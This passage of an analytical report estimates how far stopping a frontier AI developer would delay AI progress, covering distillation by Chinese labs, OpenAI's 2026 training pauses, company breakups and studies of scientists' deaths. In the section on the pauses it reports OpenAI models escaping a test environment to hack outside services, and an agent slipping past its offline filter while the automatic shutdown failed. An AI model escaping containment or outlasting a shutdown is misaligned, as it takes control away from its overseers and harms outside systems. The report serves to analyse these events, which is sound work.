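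Followers may also need the leader to raise money. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's OLMo 3 model, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that Chinese open-weight developers depend on being seen to keep up with the frontier, because this attracts investors and users. Lambert expects a funding shortage to affect their models three to nine months later. But if the leader stopped, a follower could tell investors it was about to take first place, so its funding could rise or fall.

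### Could the delay really be five years?

Another LessWrong user replied that language models had become promising enough for others to replace the three companies, and that losing them would set the field back a year or two.

These estimates imply very different paces. Suppose all three stopped and open-weight developers, four months behind, took over the lead. The delay formula gives the pace at which each estimate would be right:

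| Estimated delay | Pace, for a capability two years away | Pace, for a capability five years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 2 years | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 5 years | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10 years | 0.19 | 0.36 |

With λ at 0.5, a pace of 0.33 means that only a ninth of the world's frontier research effort is left. That could be right after the loss of the three companies that set nearly all the recent records, but it requires their staff and chips to stay idle. If half of the lost effort moved to other developers, the pace would be 0.75, and a capability two years away would arrive about 14 months late rather than five years late.

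Growth would also shorten the delay. If the remaining ninth tripled every year, as the world's AI compute did in 2025, it would regain the old total in two years, so the slowdown could add at most two years. Losing these companies' current effort would therefore not be enough to cause a delay of 5–10 years. Investors would also have to lose interest, or other developers would have to fail to find the next important method.

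Investors are much less likely to lose interest now than they would have been in 2020. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists Meta and SpaceX's AI division alongside OpenAI as companies working on models with around 10 trillion weights. Every developer also already knows that large language models and reasoning models work, so stopping the leader can only prevent its next demonstration.

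DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute to build a model like GPT-3, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a summary of Ben Cottier's study. But they hadn't realised how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with scale. Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3's demonstration brought their work forward by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. At six months each, the field would have to lose ten such demonstrations to fall five years behind. However, the guess applies to two rich, well-prepared laboratories, and others might have taken longer.

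### How distillation works

A company can copy a leader's ideas without leaving a trace. There is more evidence of dependence when a company trains on the leader's outputs, because the leader has records of the requests.

In the original sense of distillation, one model learns to match the probabilities that another assigns to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough for that, so competitors train on the written answers. Lambert describes how this fits into training in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*:

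1. The developer collects tasks for the stronger model, called the teacher. A typical set has about a million, and finding good ones is often the hardest part.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. Without the reasoning, the answers are much harder to learn from.
3. It filters the answers and trains its own model, the student, to predict them word by word. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning.
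4. It lets the student attempt more tasks, trains it on the best attempts, and then uses a lot of reinforcement learning.

The teacher model contributes little to the reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute for that stage, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Finishing a distilled model therefore still takes a lot of compute.

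### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It argued that the three companies' advances depended "in significant part" on American models.

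By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies. It published figures for five of them in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
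| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors, and Anthropic believes MiniMax set up its own reselling service to collect such conversations.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, supported the accusations that month. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

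China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, called Anthropic's earlier accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

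Everyone in this argument has an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips. Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but the original R1 came out more than six months before GPT-5, so they may mean later versions. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release, and Lambert thinks that was probably too soon for Fable 5 to have had any effect.

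### How far does distillation narrow the gap?

The best estimate, from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), is that distillation probably makes up for part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but not all of it. One piece of evidence is a set of small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. To get the same score on a science test without distillation, a developer would have needed several times more compute for the first stage of training. The saving was far larger on a mathematics test, which suggests that distillation transfers narrow skills better than general ability. The distilled models still scored lower than R1 on the science test, where R1 got 71.5%, the largest Qwen model 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%.

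Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic first attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments), compared with about 20 billion in OLMo 3's entire supervised fine-tuning set. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. He doubted that anyone could easily express the benefit in months.

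Anthropic found in its own experiments that fewer exchanges than these companies had collected could produce "significant uplift" in coding and reasoning. Lambert and others think the effect is shrinking, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. This worked, though it was less efficient and gave slightly odd results.

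ByteDance is a rare example of a large Chinese developer that reportedly chose not to distil. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the practice in 2023 and accepted slower progress. Several smaller companies on Anthropic's list have since overtaken ByteDance. This fits the view that distillation helps, but one company is weak evidence, especially since ByteDance also differs from those competitors in size and business.

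### What if the teacher stopped improving?

Suppose distillation makes a follower's compute three times as effective. If the follower lost this benefit but its compute tripled every year, it would take about a year to make up for it. The loss would widen the gap once but would not permanently slow the follower.

A year is probably too high, because the follower could keep the data it had already collected and train on the outputs of another model. The agencies report that Chinese companies used models from four American developers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Z.ai tried to use Claude Fable to improve its models' hacking skills, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards interfered, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company.

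The teacher doesn't have to be the best model available. Lambert notes that teams building fully open models have often got better results from a smaller, less obvious teacher. Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

A distilled model can also surpass the model it was distilled from. An April 2026 White House memorandum stated that models built through unauthorised distillation don't reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Within Anthropic, a Sonnet model once overtook the larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus.

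If there were no American models left to distill, Chinese developers could pay experts to write training examples, as American companies do. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that China has no well-developed industry for this, but expects one to grow if there is demand. It predicts a "temporary setback", mainly for independent developers, since large technology companies have data from their own users. Anthropic's later accusations of distillation against Alibaba and Xiaomi suggest that large companies find it useful too.

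Followers would also lose the leader's model as a research tool. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Here, too, another company's model could take over much of the work.

Most of this wouldn't matter if only OpenAI stopped. Anthropic or Google would probably take the lead, and none of these accusations involves either company training on OpenAI's outputs.

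### Did progress slow when the lead changed hands?

The lead has already passed between companies several times. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. OpenAI then took the lead by scaling it up, while Google fell behind for several years. According to scaling01, the trend in capabilities has clearly changed once in about five years, and arguably twice, each time by accelerating. The first change came with OpenAI's reasoning models in late 2024, and the second with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when AI agents became much more useful. Anthropic had been a follower in reasoning models but still went on to lead in agents.

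Anthropic's pace after taking the lead is a better test of whether it depended on having a leader to follow. In the simplest version of Gan's model, a follower drops to about a fifth of its old speed once it catches up. Anthropic took the record in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, and five months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Part of that rise came from recalculation, since GPT-6 Astra's score went up by three points without any change to the model. If recalculation added as much to Anthropic's score, Anthropic still gained 8.5 points in five months, or about 20 a year, compared with the usual 14. Anthropic didn't slow down, although OpenAI remained close enough for Anthropic to keep learning from it.

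Meta had the leading open-weight model in mid-2024 and then fell behind. It reportedly considered abandoning the largest version of its next open model in favour of a closed one. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot took its place, and the gap between open and closed models stayed roughly the same. This shows that open-weight developers could keep pace without Meta. But they still had closed models to learn from, so it doesn't show that they could keep pace without OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

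The steady gap also doesn't show how much followers depend on the frontier. They would stay a fixed distance behind if they mainly copied the leaders, but also if they worked independently and their compute grew at the same rate as the leaders'. Epoch AI tentatively offers the second explanation.

The history of new methods gives more reason for concern. Epoch AI notes that transformer-based language models, the study of how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek has also invented useful techniques, but most of them make known kinds of model cheaper to train or run. A company with few chips has good reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, but it may not have enough chips to test whether they work on a large model.

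Finding new directions therefore depends more on the leading companies than scaling known methods does. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only companies that could find the next one, and are equally likely to do so. Reasoning models and useful agents arrived about 14 months apart. If that is the average wait, stopping one of the three would lengthen it by seven months, to 21. Two events are very little evidence for an average, but seven months is close to Cottier's estimate for GPT-3. Any developer with enough chips can continue scaling a method that already works, so a stop would delay that work mainly through the gap and the lost research effort.

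## What happened when AI developers were paused, barred or broken up?

Nobody has yet permanently shut down a frontier AI developer. The evidence comes from short pauses, a threatened walkout and the failures of smaller companies, each of which covers only part of the question.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running any research job that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored code execution fairly quickly in a more restricted form, then checked each kind of job before letting it restart.

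A second problem followed within weeks, when OpenAI concluded from its tests on 6 August that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking skills in its unreleased model Astra. By OpenAI's definition, a model with critical skills can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules.

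On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

Astra still came out soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and would need stronger safeguards. By 11 September it was on sale as GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

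The next pause began with an incident on 20 September. OpenAI was training an agent to answer research questions using a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

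OpenAI stopped that run, then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for resuming: proof that it had closed the gap, and further attempts to break the system. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found several more flaws. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

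OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. The wider halt may have been shorter, because KQED reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on Friday 25 September. If everything except the affected run continued until then, most of the company's frontier training stopped for less than a week.

For one model, though, the delay was longer than the pause. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better safeguards, so the project also lost the time already spent on the abandoned run.

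### What the other developers did

In August, frontier AI development as a whole seemed to be slowing. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described it as "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors. He also backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up.

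Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by six weeks and said no incident had prompted the decision, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch reporting. The delay is longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined. Any effect on the frontier would appear only when the model would otherwise have been ready.

Meanwhile, new models kept appearing:

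| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Announces the two-week pause | |
| 1 September | Confirms Astra's critical hacking skills | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| September | Has GPT-6 Astra on sale by the 11th | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses its most capable models | |
| 23 October | | Moonshot starts selling Kimi K3.1 Pro |
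| 5 November | Releases GPT-6 Cyber | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Google has two more models, Hydrogen and Neon, out by the 19th |

OpenAI was level with its closest competitor again soon after the second pause. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after training resumed. The model matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index and was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*.

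Progress at the frontier didn't visibly slow either. Claude Fable 5.2 came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra and scored five points higher on Epoch AI's index, more than twice the usual gain over that time.

### What can pauses this short show?

These releases are weak evidence about what happened during the pauses, because companies had probably started work on most of the models months earlier. On 6 October, five days after OpenAI resumed training, it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported. OpenAI must have trained that model before or between the halts. If Google or Anthropic had quietly slowed its research in September, the effect might not have reached customers before 2027.

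The delay to the frontier was probably too small to detect. A temporary pause can't delay the frontier by more than its own length, so the September pause delayed it by at most 11 days. If both pauses held up the same model, the maximum delay is 25 days, plus any extra time the largest run stayed on hold.

Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, OpenAI's record-setting models came out 28 to 65 days apart, so a three-week delay would not have stood out from the normal variation.

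OpenAI later said that the September pause hurt its competitive position. That is plausible, since Anthropic released the next record-setting model. But OpenAI had a reason to present the pause as a sacrifice, because it was asking for common safety standards that would stop cautious companies from falling behind. It hasn't published the evidence needed to check its claim, such as its release plans from before the pause.

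The new safeguards could cause a longer delay than either pause. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. A company with a fixed number of chips that monitored everything this way would have about 83% of its computing left for the work itself, and would need a year to do ten months' work. The real loss is smaller, because the overhead applies to running models and not to the rest of training. Unlike a pause, it continues for as long as the company keeps the safeguards.

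The pauses provide almost no evidence about redeployment, because nobody had to leave. OpenAI kept its staff, chips and products throughout. It could also use some of the chips for other work, and needed to, having just turned away paying customers. A permanent shutdown would affect staff, chips and products very differently.

### The staff who nearly left OpenAI

OpenAI came much closer to breaking up in 2023. On Friday 17 November, its board dismissed Altman, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. By Monday morning Microsoft had offered to hire both to lead a new research group. Microsoft had also promised jobs to all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, and more than 700 of them then signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman there unless the board resigned.

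Much of the project would not have had to move, because OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres and Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that week that his company had the people, compute, data and legal rights to continue if OpenAI disappeared. Few other developers, if stopped, would have a successor so well prepared to continue their work.

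Customers reacted just as quickly. The Information reported that more than 100 of OpenAI's customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Others approached Google and the Canadian developer Cohere. These were only enquiries, but they show that large customers started looking for a replacement within days.

OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman late on 21 November, so the mass move never happened. Fewer employees would probably have gone than signed. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which gave them a strong financial reason to make any threat that would bring Altman back. Business Insider later reported that many did not want to work for Microsoft.

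Even this five-day crisis delayed some work by weeks. OpenAI had planned to open a shop for customised versions of ChatGPT that November, but opened it on 10 January after telling developers that "unexpected things" had kept it busy. The crisis delayed a product rather than a capability, but a group of employees that actually changed companies would presumably have lost more time.

Some of the people involved later left OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and resigned in May 2024. By September his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion. Investors are evidently willing to back a well-known researcher within four months of a resignation, even if the new company has no product to sell.

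### Researchers who did leave

Stability AI, a British company, became famous in 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that makes pictures from text. By early 2024 it was struggling to pay for its rented chips. In March, Forbes reported that Robin Rombach and other researchers behind the original model had resigned. The chief executive, Emad Mostaque, left the same week.

On 1 August Rombach and several former colleagues announced a new company, Black Forest Labs, with $31 million from investors. They released their first image model, FLUX.1, the same day, about four and a half months after the news of their departure. In the company's own tests, the best version of FLUX.1 beat the strongest version of Stable Diffusion 3. Within two weeks xAI was using the model to make images in its chatbot, Grok.

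Stability AI survived too. New investors reportedly put in $80 million, and suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of its debts. It released the weights of a medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3 model in June and an improved version in October. People who wanted a downloadable image model could then choose between two developers instead of one, and there is no sign that they had to wait longer for a better model.

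This is the clearest case of a team taking its tacit knowledge elsewhere and quickly surpassing its former employer. But image models are much cheaper to train than frontier language models. FLUX.1 has 12 billion weights, while several companies were working on language models with around 10 trillion in 2026. A few researchers with $31 million could not have continued one of those projects.

A team that moved to a much richer company took longer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI. The start-up had just released a language model it described as close to GPT-4. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection stayed in business but switched to selling AI services to companies.

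Suleyman's group at Microsoft released its first large language model built entirely in-house, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, 17 months after the move. It debuted 13th in a popular ranking based on users' preferences. Microsoft had less reason to hurry than an independent developer, since it could already sell OpenAI's models. Suleyman has said that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted the size of the models Microsoft could train until the companies renegotiated it in October 2025.

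The Inflection case therefore shows that staff can change employers almost overnight without continuing the same project. Microsoft first put Suleyman in charge of its consumer products, including the Copilot assistant. If an AI company hires a stopped developer's researchers and gives them different work, much of their effort no longer goes into frontier development.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

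Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, lost its most important researchers two years before it ran out of money. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on language models at Google, where Shazeer co-invented the transformer. In August 2024 Google hired them back along with about 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees, in a reported $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to the company's technology. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

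Soon afterwards the company stopped competing to build the largest language models. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that this had become "insanely expensive". The company focused on its app and used other developers' models more.

The company declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. By early December a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In its announcement of the auction, the company said the service will continue under the new owner and adult users' data will move with it.

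Character.AI's bankruptcy sale took less than eight weeks, despite objections from 42 attorneys general to the transfer of users' conversations. This suggests that a bankruptcy court can pass a working AI product to a new owner quickly. It doesn't show how long a frontier research project would take to recover, because Character.AI no longer had one. The price was about 1% of what Google had paid two years earlier, which also suggests that little remained.

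### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the most prominent government action against a single leading AI developer, the US government cut Anthropic off from some of its customers but did not restrict its research. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

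On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI had made a similar agreement a few days earlier.

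By May, the Pentagon had agreements with several more companies, including Google, for its classified networks, but not with Anthropic. Competitors had therefore taken over much of the business within about two months. Replacing the software took longer than signing the contracts, and the government had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the order and the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law.

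Anthropic continued development throughout the dispute and released the record-setting Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 102 days after the president's order. The Pentagon contract was worth at most about 1.2% of the company's revenue for the first half of the year. The dispute may have brought in new customers, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after the order.

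In January 2025 the US government put China's Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to listed companies without a licence. Z.ai kept releasing models, and by June 2026 GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind the best closed models on short hacking tasks. The listing raised the company's costs but didn't stop its work, because it could still use chips it already had, Chinese chips and data centres owned by others. How much faster it would have progressed without the listing is unknown.

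A ban on a product can affect its users only briefly. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI block ChatGPT there for four weeks in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while use of tools to get around the block rose.

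### Do idle chips find new users?

In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built in Memphis. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, agreed to provide more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. xAI was still in business but had moved its own training to a newer site, which left the chips surplus.

In March 2025, Semafor reported that Microsoft had given up an option to buy nearly $12 billion of extra capacity from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. OpenAI took the capacity instead.

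Both deals happened when developers wanted more compute than they could get. Stopping OpenAI would free up far more chips than either deal involved. At the end of 2025, the company was using the equivalent of roughly eight times the chips in Colossus 1. Competitors could probably take them over in stages, because most would already be installed and connected to power. They would still need to finance the contracts, move their data and adapt their software.

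Some data centres fail to find tenants. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to local media, as much as 80% of some newly built AI computing capacity in China was unused. Inexperienced investors had built many of the centres in remote places with cheap electricity, and the designs did not suit the work customers wanted to do. A frontier developer's data centres would be easier to let because they are built for the work its competitors do. But if a stop frightened investors or reduced demand for AI, even good chips might stay idle for months.

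### How much redeployment do these cases support?

The table shows what happened to each company's assets.

| Case | Staff | Chips | Money | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Stayed | Stayed | Products kept earning | Stayed |
| OpenAI's crisis, 2023 | Over 700 threatened to leave within days; almost all stayed | Already belonged to Microsoft | Share sale later went ahead | Over 100 contacted Anthropic within days |
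| Stability AI, 2024 | Leading researchers launched a rival in about 4.5 months | Rented | $31 million for the new company, about $80 million for the old | xAI used the rival's model within two weeks |
| Inflection AI, 2024 | Most joined Microsoft at once; first large model after 17 months | Rented | About $650 million from Microsoft | Inflection changed its business |
| Character.AI, 2024–2026 | About 30 joined Google two years before bankruptcy | Rented | Platform sold for over $32 million within eight weeks | Service to continue under a new owner |
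| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Stayed | Stayed | Contract worth up to $200 million at risk | Pentagon signed with OpenAI the same day |

Customers move fastest, and the companies that take them on have less compute left for research. Suppose every developer uses half its compute for research and half for customers, and OpenAI has 28% of the total. If OpenAI stops and its chips stay idle, the others still have 72% of the earlier research compute. If they also serve all of OpenAI's customers with the chips they already have, research compute falls to 44% of its old level. With λ at 0.5, the pace then drops to 0.66 of its old level instead of 0.85.

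In practice the other developers would turn some customers away or raise their prices, as OpenAI's halt on new subscriptions suggests. The chip shortage would also end once they had rented OpenAI's chips. But for the first few months after a stop, redeployment could slow frontier research further. Anthropic used its deal for Colossus 1 partly to raise Claude's usage limits, so even chips that another developer gets quickly don't all go into research.

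The time that staff and chips take to become productive again matters less than whether they return to frontier research at all. Take the earlier example of a developer with 30% of the research effort, a runner-up one month behind and a capability two years away:

| What happens to the developer's research effort | Frontier delay in months |
|---|---|
| 70% moves to others immediately | 2.2 |
| 70% moves after 6 months | 2.9 |
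| 70% moves after 17 months | 4.3 |
| None moves | 5.9 |

A six-month wait is slightly longer than Black Forest Labs needed, and a 17-month wait matches the time Suleyman's group took to release its first large model at Microsoft. Even with the longer wait, the delay would be more than a quarter shorter than if nobody continued the work.

A figure of 70% seems reasonable for a company that failed financially while demand for AI was high. Its researchers would have many job offers, and cloud companies would want to rent its chips to other customers. The figure is still a guess, because the companies that broke up were small and none was at the frontier. Their staff were also free to continue the same work elsewhere. An order that prohibited the research itself, and not just the company, could make the figure much lower.

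## What do interruptions in other fields show?

Economists have studied hundreds of cases in other fields where an eminent scientist died suddenly, a laboratory burned down or a war cut researchers off from foreign colleagues. They followed some of these cases over 20 years, so their studies are better evidence about a permanent loss than OpenAI's 11-day pause. The oldest evidence concerns how often someone else makes the same discovery.

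### Would somebody else have made the discovery?

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone within hours of each other in 1876. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each invented the jet engine in the 1930s without the other's help. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor turns out to be, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

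The sociologist Robert Merton argued that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that several people would make them, and that those made only once need a special explanation. He collected 261 cases of multiples in 1961, by the count in the blog (Roughly) Daily. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that other scientists later rediscovered.

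If Merton was right, stopping one team should cause little delay. But Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of independent discoveries show only that such discoveries can happen. The lists don't come from a survey of all ideas, so they leave out those that only one person discovered and those that nobody did.

The lists also count inventions that were similar but not identical. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce are both listed as inventors of the integrated circuit in 1959, but Kilby connected the parts with wires attached by hand, while Noyce's design had the connections printed on the chip. Noyce's design suited mass production, so losing him might have delayed cheap computers more than losing Kilby.

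Merton accepted part of this objection. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that a discovery is inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed. If funders support fewer teams, a problem may go unsolved for a long time. Merton also thought that other scientists would eventually repeat a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many people of lesser talent to do so. Losing the best team could therefore slow progress more than the team's size suggests.

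In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate the missing cases. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, no one reaches for 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, two for each of 184, and three for each of 61. Merton's list had a similar pattern, with 179 pairs and 51 triples. If discoveries work this way, 58% of those made (368 out of 632) have only one discoverer.

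In the same model, with m researchers per apple, the share of apples that somebody reaches is 1 − e^(−m). That share is 63% when m = 1 and 50% when m = 0.7, so removing 30% of the researchers reduces discoveries by about 20%. In the earlier formula for the pace of research, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.64, slightly above the middle value of 0.5.

This only weakly supports that value, because other patterns could produce similar numbers of pairs and triples. Price's model also assumes that every discovery is equally easy and every researcher is equally able.

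### What happens after a star scientist dies?

A sudden death removes a scientist for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly, at an average age of 57. They identified 5,267 coauthors at US medical schools, matched nearly all of them with similar researchers whose eminent coauthor had lived, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

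The bereaved coauthors published 5–8% less, with papers weighted by the influence of the journal, and their output did not recover. The drop became statistically clear only after three or four years. The researchers suggest that it was delayed because coauthors could keep working on the star's last ideas for a while and their existing grants had not yet run out. Output fell more among coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's. But it did not fall more among coauthors of stars with links to grant panels, which suggests that losing the star's ideas mattered more than losing the star's influence.

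Eleven years later, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to stars' research topics after they died. They examined 452 deaths, both sudden and expected, and compared 3,076 narrow topics on which those stars had recently published with 31,142 similar topics whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers on the topic, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase fully offset the decline.

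Both findings can be true because Azoulay and colleagues followed people in 2008 and topics in 2019. Former collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers on the topics, so their decline had little effect on the total:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

The direct estimate was 5.2%, with a margin of error that includes zero. The collaborators suffered a lasting loss, but research on the topic continued because other people moved into it.

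Those people were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing on the topic, not the star's established competitors. They also did good work. The number of papers by non-collaborators that were among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited three-quarters hardly changed.

Few of the star scientists had the power to block outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. Most of the newcomers chose topics that had lost an especially accomplished star, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had not wanted to challenge the stars while they were alive.

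These results do not show that a topic is better off without its star. The researchers counted only papers that the star did not write. They also measured the number and influence of papers rather than the timing of discoveries, so a particular discovery could still have come years later than it would have if the star had lived.

### What happens after a laboratory is destroyed?

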